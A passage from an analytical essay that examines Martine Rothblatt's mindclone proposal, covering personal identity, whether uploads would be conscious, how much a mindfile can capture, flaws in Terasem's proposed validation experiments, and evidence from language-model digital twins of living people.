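By 2012 Rothblatt had softened her position. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) still denies that separate experiences make separate people, since anyone can be "of two minds" and remain one person. But someone torn over a job offer can weigh both sides and decide, whereas Maria can't weigh the reasons of a mindclone she hasn't spoken to for a decade. Rothblatt also allows "no fault" separation, modelled on divorce. A version who wanted a separate legal identity would ask psychologists to certify that that version had become different enough to be a new person.

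This is a large concession. If the psychologists would be discovering that there are now two people, then one identity doesn't always last permanently. It is unclear why psychologists are needed if the law would merely be declaring that there are two. Rothblatt also calls the single, constant identity that we maintain even within one brain a "fiction", though she thinks it is a useful one. If it is a fiction, then "the mindclone is the same person" may be a proposal about how to treat mindclones rather than a fact about them.

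In *Mindclone Technoselves*, a 2013 book chapter, Rothblatt asks whether a mindclone's legal identity is separate from the original's or unified with it. Her glossary defines a mindclone as a software mind that experts judge close enough to the original to share a single identity. This makes "unified" true by definition, because a software mind with its own identity wouldn't count as a mindclone. The definition gives a court no rule for handling a case in which an original person and a software mind met it in 2040 but no longer do.

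### Survival without identity

The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way out of these difficulties in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the kind of case he had in mind, as Chalmers describes it, surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and each half works well and keeps much of the original character. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the patient. Yet if the transplant of one half would have counted as survival, it is strange to say that the patient died because both transplants succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters is the patient's psychological connection to both survivors, not identity.

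Mind Matters (2025) retells the problem with a man named Smith, whose technician secretly downloads his pattern into two new bodies instead of one. Each wakes up convinced that he is Smith, and both have equally good reason to think so. On Parfit's view, it is a mistake to ask which of them is right, since each of them gives Smith what he wanted from survival.

This gives much more sensible results in Maria's case. Both successors could inherit her promises and debts from before 2040, and neither would be responsible for what the other did afterwards. Her mindclone could still matter to her in the way her own future does. But Chalmers notes that it is unclear whether BioDave and DigiDave would have equal rights to Dave's possessions. Olson thinks his kidnapping example is a problem here too, because he would care which of the two the kidnappers tortured, although he admits he may be wrong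 about what is in his own interest.

Rothblatt could adopt most of this, and doing so would probably improve her theory, but she would have to stop saying that the mindclone is the same person.

### Two sympathetic philosophers

In Terasem's journal, Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who wrote his doctoral dissertation on personal identity, accepts Rothblatt's central idea (More, 2008). He holds that people survive if enough information about them continues, even in different matter and with a different structure. He would happily swap his heart for a turbine, for example, if it did the job. Along with memories, he counts long-term projects and values, including what people aspire to be. A revived person could, for example, go back to building up their literary collection.

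More was answering the writer George Dvorsky, who had criticised Rothblatt's ideas in a 2007 blog post, "Martine's mindfiles". More thought Dvorsky had made the classic mistake of treating memories as all that matters. This reply fits Rothblatt's view, since her list of bemes has always included values and attitudes. But it answers only the objection that a mindfile leaves too much out. Someone who thinks a mindclone is a mere copy will still think so if it has the person's ambitions, because a student can take up a dead composer's project and finish the opera without becoming the composer.

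More also argues that a person rebuilt from accurate information would be "just as good as the original", since ordinary remembering already involves rebuilding the past from traces. "Just as good" is a judgement of value, which puts him closer to Parfit than to Rothblatt.

Chalmers is less certain. He weighs the argument about DigiDave against an argument for survival. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills him, so the wholly artificial Dave after 100 months should still be Dave. If he survives this over years, he should also survive it over hours or seconds, and it isn't obvious why replacing everything at once should be different. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it. In a 2009 survey of 931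 philosophers, 38% leaned towards saying that someone survives a teleporter that rebuilds them from new matter, and 31% towards saying that they die.

Terasem proposes reconstructive uploading, which rebuilds a mind from records. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a person survives this kind of uploading if and only if they survive the other kinds. Optimists can regard a reconstructed Einstein as Einstein waking from a long coma, while pessimists can regard him as at best a copy.

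This gives Rothblatt some support, but less than it first appears. The records Chalmers has in mind may include detailed brain scans, which a superintelligent AI would use to rebuild something close to a working duplicate of the original system. His best argument for survival also depends on gradual replacement, during which one stream of consciousness continues. A mindclone is made from a mindfile without those intermediate stages, and Chalmers says the pessimist's best reply is that a person survives gradual replacement only because of them.

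### Seeming conscious

It is pointless to ask whether a mindclone's experiences are yours if it has none. Wang (2026), a philosopher of cognitive science, argues that the whole debate about identity depends on whether an upload has the same consciousness as the original.

In her Stanford lecture, Rothblatt tried to settle this with an argument she credits to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, that whatever seems real is real enough. None of us can be certain that anyone else is conscious, so we go by appearances, and she thinks we should treat software the same way. The American judge Potter Stewart couldn't define obscenity but said he knew it when he saw it, and Rothblatt says the same of consciousness.

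Rothblatt's comparison of consciousness to obscenity undermines her argument. Obscenity depends on how something strikes the people looking at it, so their reaction is good evidence that it is obscene. But consciousness is a matter of how things are for the one who has it, and onlookers can't see that.

Rothblatt makes a better argument in her January 2011 essay. She says that she can't observe her spouse's feelings directly but can infer them with confidence from years of words and actions. A mindclone and its original would be even closer, so they could infer each other's states more easily. However, we trust such inferences partly because other people have brains like ours and weren't built to imitate anyone. Mindware would be designed to make a mindclone respond as its original would, so we should expect good mindware to produce a convincing performance whether or not the mindclone feels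 anything.

Some critics go further and deny that an upload could be conscious. Mind Matters' *Consciousness Can't Be Uploaded as AI?* (2025) reports that William Egginton, a humanities professor at Johns Hopkins University, considers it impossible to upload a mind to achieve immortality. The article adds that turning someone's memories into bits produces only a simulation of the person.

Chalmers has a good answer to the general claim. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like the computer. In his example, Dave's neurons are gradually replaced and his behaviour never changes. It would be very odd if his consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or slowly faded while he kept insisting that everything looked as vivid as ever. So Chalmers concludes that Dave would probably remain conscious throughout.

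But this argument applies to a system whose parts interact as the parts of the brain do. Rothblatt's argument requires only that the outward behaviour match, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. One can therefore accept that machines could be conscious and still doubt that a mindclone would be.

Another objection is to Rothblatt's claim that a dead person waits in biostasis for mindware. We can call a patient's consciousness suspended under anaesthetic because the brain will resume what it was doing. A folder of videos and diaries was never conscious, so it has no consciousness to resume. At best, mindware would start a new process from a description of the old one.

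A supporter could concede any one of these points without conceding the others. Olson grants for the sake of argument that a computer could be conscious, but still holds that a person is a particular material thing, not a pattern. Someone who believes people are patterns may think that one pattern becomes two when a mindclone and its original diverge, and so deny that one person can be two. Someone who agrees with Rothblatt on both questions can still doubt that behaviour is enough evidence of a mind. Comparing a mindclone's answers with its original's would show how alike they are, but even if the answers matched perfectly, Hopkins and Olson would still say the mindclone was a copy.

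## Whether recorded data could be enough

A mindclone could only be as good as the mindfile it is built from. In her 2008 paper on bemes, Rothblatt hypothesized that bringing a person back takes "far fewer bemes" than that person has experienced. She reasoned that people forget most of what happens to them, so a copy needs only what remains, which is a fairly constant pattern of behaviour and thought plus specific memories of varying strength. She compared the result to a compact disc, which doesn't reproduce a live performance exactly but sounds equivalent.

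Because people forget, a mind holds much less than the person has lived through, but that doesn't mean anyone could recover its contents from photographs, diaries and questionnaires. For example, a thousand hours of video of someone may never reveal their bank PIN, even though it is only four digits long.

The compact disc is a less helpful comparison here than it was for whether bemes are discrete. Its engineers knew what they could safely leave out. People can't hear vibrations faster than about 20,000 a second, and a theorem shows that sampling a sound at slightly more than twice that rate captures everything they can hear. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a copy of a mind could leave out. A disc also only has to play back one performance, whereas a mindclone would have to answer questions nobody asked its original. That is more like working out from a pianist's recordings how she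 would have played a piece she never recorded.

### How much a person remembers

Rothblatt's 2008 paper gives one terabyte as "a frequently quoted figure" for all that a typical person remembers. According to her endnote, the figure comes from Microsoft's MyLifeBits project, which estimated that a terabyte would store everything except video for 83 years, at about 33 megabytes a day. Constant video would need another 200 terabytes. These estimates are for a recording of a life, including everything the person forgot, so they don't measure how much a person remembers. In the same endnote, Rothblatt cites Merkle's estimate that what we remember would fit into one gigabyte, a thousandth of a terabyte. By 2012 she had lowered her figure to "a few gigabytes", citing the psychologist Thomas Landauer.

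Landauer's estimate, published in 1986, was lower still, at around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle explains that he finds Landauer's method interesting because it doesn't rely on counting synapses, the connections between the brain's nerve cells. Other researchers had counted them and assumed that each one holds a few bits. This gives an enormous total, since there may be ten trillion to a thousand trillion synapses, but nobody knows how many contribute to memory.

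Landauer instead examined experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later answered questions about the material. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard it showed how much they had retained. They retained about two bits for each second of study, whatever the material. At that rate, a person would take in some 370 megabytes over seventy years of waking life, and forgetting would reduce the total.

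So Rothblatt could have used a much smaller number than she did, and storage is clearly no obstacle to her plan. But Landauer measured how well people recognize what they have encountered before, not how someone's voice changes when she mentions her brother or what makes her lose her temper. His bits are also useful only to a brain that can already interpret them. The word "Paris" takes five bytes, but it means little to a reader who knows nothing about cities. Landauer himself speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than the stored facts require. Mindware would have to do whatever that extra capacity does.

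### Singling someone out

In 2012 Rothblatt also argued that a short list of traits can produce a great many personalities. The number of ways to choose *k* traits from *n* is *n*! / (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!), where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Choosing four traits from 24 gives (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 10,626 types.

With eight billion people in the world, each type would have about 750,000 members on average. Longer lists soon avoid this overlap. There are over ten billion ways to choose ten traits from fifty, enough to give everyone a different combination.

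Singling out one person takes very little information. If each yes-or-no question halves the number of remaining candidates, 33 questions, or 33 bits, are enough to pick one person out of eight billion. A combination of traits can therefore be unique to one person and still leave out nearly everything about that person. A passport number also identifies one person, but it contains no information about how that person would comfort a friend.

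The number of traits to combine is also unclear. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who writes many of Terasem's questionnaires, analysed thousands of people's answers to a 100-item personality test. When he set the software to find five dimensions, it produced the standard "Big Five", which include extraversion and conscientiousness. When he used a common statistical rule to set the number instead, he got fifteen. In Terasem's journal in 2023, he called the Big Five "only a starting point" for describing individuals in serious detail.

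### From mindfile to mindclone

Terasem built two free websites, CyBeRev (short for "cybernetic beingness revival") and LifeNaut, where people could create mindfiles. In a 2010 notice of a talk by Rothblatt, IEET explained that Terasem kept the two similar projects apart mainly as a precaution against failure. CyBeRev offered more than 100,000 of Bainbridge's questions. Answering them all, at one every ten seconds, would take about 280 hours.

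Novoa, writing in Terasem's journal in 2025, thinks that twenty minutes a day for five years produces a strong mindfile. That comes to about 600 hours, or 38 waking days. He recommends short clips of everyday moods and gestures over holiday footage, and suggests asking friends and relatives to contribute.

In Rothblatt's account, mindware would then turn the records into a mind by starting from a general personality type that fits the person, adding the person's own memories, and adjusting how quickly those memories fade. Terasem's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2008) describes how she expects developers to develop mindware. A candidate program extracts "consciousness settings" from a mindfile and merges them with the records. If the result shows no sign of autonomy, the developers revise the program and try again. If it does, they look after its needs, for example by giving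 it ways to communicate, and prepare it for testing. This procedure selects for programs that seem autonomous, but it doesn't guarantee that they resemble any particular person.

Rothblatt's 2011 essay is most specific about how a mindclone would forget. Mindware would compare the details a person mentions with a database of the details they could have mentioned. Suppose someone's recorded conversations include 80% of the sports scores from a week ago but only 20% of those from four weeks ago. The proportion has halved twice in three weeks, so mindware would halve the mindclone's memory for scores every ten or eleven days. It would fit different forgetting curves to other topics and make exceptions for emotional or often-repeated experiences.

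The method is ingenious, but it measures what people talk about rather than what they remember. Someone may remember last month's scores and not mention them because they are old news. The opposite error is also possible, since people retell stories they no longer really remember.

Gaps in the mindfile are a bigger problem. Rothblatt writes that a mindclone will have its original's core memories because "these will be recorded in our mindfile", but she gives no reason to expect that they will be. People keep many of their most important memories private, out of shame, grief or loyalty to someone else. Novoa advised people in 2020 to leave painful memories out, but acknowledged in 2025 that doing so might distort the reconstructed personality.

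Filling the gaps with general knowledge can also make a copy worse. In the same 2025 issue, Bainbridge recalls that his family imagined their old house in Connecticut, Bailiwick, was named after the circus owner James Bailey. According to a local history, the name came from Benoni Baley, who built the house in 1743. Mindware with access to that history might "correct" the belief in a mindclone of one of his relatives. The mindclone would then hold an accurate belief that the relative did not, which would make it a less faithful copy.

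### Two versions of an experiment

Rothblatt first described a test of her hypothesis in a 2007 lecture, which Terasem published the following year. Two psychologists would separately interview a living person for 25 hours over a year. Later, two psychologists would interview the mindclone for just as long. The teams would compare notes, and if they agreed with a probability above 80% that the person and the mindclone had the same consciousness, the mindclone would count as the continuation of the person.

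Rothblatt borrowed the 25 hours from the counselling that patients then had to complete before sex reassignment surgery. The 80% comes from a questionnaire about self-consciousness. When people took it twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.79 on one part and 0.84 on another. Rothblatt reads this as a probability of about 0.8 that the same person will get the same score again, but a correlation doesn't measure that probability. If everyone had scored five points higher the second time, the correlation would have been 1, though nobody would have got the same score twice.

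It is also hard to know whether 80% is a demanding standard, because the design includes no decoys. Psychologists might be 80% sure that the person's sister, or a mindclone of a stranger with the same job and background, was the same person. Terasem could find out by including such cases without telling the psychologists. It should also have new psychologists interview some of the living people a second time, to see how often they recognize someone as the same person.

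Rothblatt's 2012 paper *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* describes a different comparison. In the summary quoted in Terasem's journal, one group of experts reviews a person's "digitized interactions", and experts also interview software that draws on those interactions. The interviews would again last a year. Rothblatt expected the experiment to take decades. In August 2011, each of the two websites had roughly 500 participants.

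Such an experiment should start from the null hypothesis that the software does not have the original person's consciousness, and require evidence to overturn it. If the experts instead assumed that it did and looked for differences, they would find few in a short or careless interview, and the mindclone would pass for lack of evidence against it.

Rothblatt herself lists some weaknesses. She wants a more exact measure of success and better arrangements for informed consent in case the software becomes conscious. On her theory, the original person's consent also covers the mindclone, since they are the same person. But a conscious mindclone that failed the test would be a different person who had not consented.

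The main flaw in the 2012 version is that the expert panel compares the mindclone with the mindfile and never meets the person. A man whose brother drowned when they were boys might never have mentioned it in any record, though it explains why he won't let his children near water. His mindclone would know nothing about the brother and would take the children sailing. The experts couldn't count this against the mindclone, because they wouldn't know about the brother either.

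Having less data could make the test easier to pass, because a mindclone made from ten emails could contradict only those ten emails. This experiment can't test Rothblatt's hypothesis that whatever the mindfile leaves out doesn't matter, because nobody involved would know what had been left out.

Developers of prediction software deal with part of this problem by holding back some of their data for testing. Terasem could seal a fifth of each mindfile, build the mindclone from the rest, and check its answers against the sealed part. This would expose mindware that only repeats what it has read. It would not recover what is missing about the drowned brother, because the sealed records also contain only what the man chose to record.

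The 2007 design was better in this respect, since a psychologist might well hear about the brother in 25 hours of conversation. The procedure in *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* was also better, because the living original has to vouch for the mindclone. That essay also requires a mindfile of "adequate size" but doesn't specify the size. Rothblatt presumably gave up interviewing the living because many participants would die before anyone had mindware to test. But only an experiment on living people can check a mindclone against the person.

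### What chatbots can do with a mindfile

Terasem merged CyBeRev into LifeNaut in 2024, but mindware still doesn't exist. Novoa suggests building it from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and ACT-R, a computer model of human thought developed at Carnegie Mellon University.

Bainbridge describes a simpler approach in the 2026 issue of Terasem's journal. He gave ChatGPT the questionnaire answers of LifeNaut users and asked it to reply as each user. One user had marked 120 experiences as very recent, including "clean a bathroom", "take care of a sick child" and "have someone prepare a tax return for you". When asked about specific recent experiences, the chatbot talked about "warm-hearted individuals" and personal growth. Bainbridge concedes that this may show the limits of such data for preserving an individual's memories. He doesn't measure how accurate any of the replies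 were.

Some of the failure was due to the software. Bainbridge used ChatGPT-4o, which was old by 2026, in a system that reduced each file to questions and answers before the conversation began. A better system could have listed the bathroom and the tax return, but it still couldn't have identified whose bathroom it was, because the questionnaire didn't include that question.

Another of Bainbridge's examples shows a problem that better software might not solve. One person claimed to have 44 of the 100 traits in a personality test very strongly, and most of the 44 were flattering. The chatbot accordingly described itself as sociable, patient and compassionate. When Bainbridge asked how it would respond to being called neurotic, it said it would treat the remark as an opportunity for self-reflection. He points out that answers to such a test may describe the person someone wishes to be. A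 copy made from them would have the original's self-image but might not have their temperament.

### Digital twins of living people

Much better evidence comes from researchers who build "digital twins", language-model imitations of particular living people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews some of this work. Unlike the Terasem experiment, these studies compare the imitation with the person. They also allow for the fact that people don't always agree with themselves. The researchers ask participants the same questions again two weeks later and calculate

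normalised accuracy = how often the twin matches the person ÷ how often the person matches their own earlier answers.

A score of 1 means that the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model. They tested the resulting digital twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, a personality test, and economic games, in which people make choices about money. A separate project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences, shopping decisions and other topics.

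| Twins | What the model knew | Test | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Demographic facts only | General Social Survey | 0.74 |
| Park and colleagues | Interview | General Social Survey | 0.83 |
| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey answers | General Social Survey | 0.86 |
| Park and colleagues | Interview | Big Five personality test | 0.80 |
| Park and colleagues | Interview | Economic games | 0.66 |
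| Twin-2K-500 | Questionnaire answers | Questions from the dataset | 0.88 |

These results support Rothblatt's hypothesis. An interview covers a tiny fraction of what someone has experienced, yet it is enough to predict many of their opinions nearly as well as they could themselves. This is evidence against the view that only a brain scan could capture a person's attitudes.

But the scores make the twins look more individual than they are. A model given only demographic facts about someone scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey. The interview raised this to 0.83, which closed about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Adding survey answers closed a little under half of it. Most of the twins' success therefore comes from information about the kind of person they are imitating.

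For Twin-2K-500, the 0.88 corresponds to an unadjusted accuracy of about 0.72, so participants must have matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. The twin's errors may also differ in kind from the person's inconsistencies. Someone who wavers between two answers still varies around their own opinion, while a twin may repeatedly err towards what a typical person of that age and background would say. These two patterns can't be distinguished from a single accuracy score.

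The weakest result is for the economic games, where people make choices instead of describing themselves. That should worry Terasem, whose mindfiles rely heavily on what people write about themselves. Rothblatt's 80% threshold also looks too low, although it concerned the judgement of psychologists and so isn't strictly comparable with these results. If predicting someone's answers 80% as well as they do were enough, a model given one interview transcript would already have passed on the General Social Survey, but nobody considers that model to be the person interviewed.

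These studies mainly test four of Rothblatt's seven kinds of beme: personality, beliefs, attitudes and values. They hardly test mannerisms or feelings, and they provide almost no evidence about recollections, which she considers crucial to identity. For example, a twin that correctly predicts someone's views on marriage may not be able to name that person's spouse.

The studies also used data that researchers had collected for the purpose. *Synthetic Personalities* notes a lack of published twins built from existing mixed data, such as customer records and repeated surveys. A mindfile, which may hold diaries, home videos and half-finished questionnaires, is even messier. Terasem could test how much that matters with LifeNaut's living users. It could build a twin from each user's mindfile, then ask both the user and the twin about things the file never mentions, starting with the memories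 the user considers most important.
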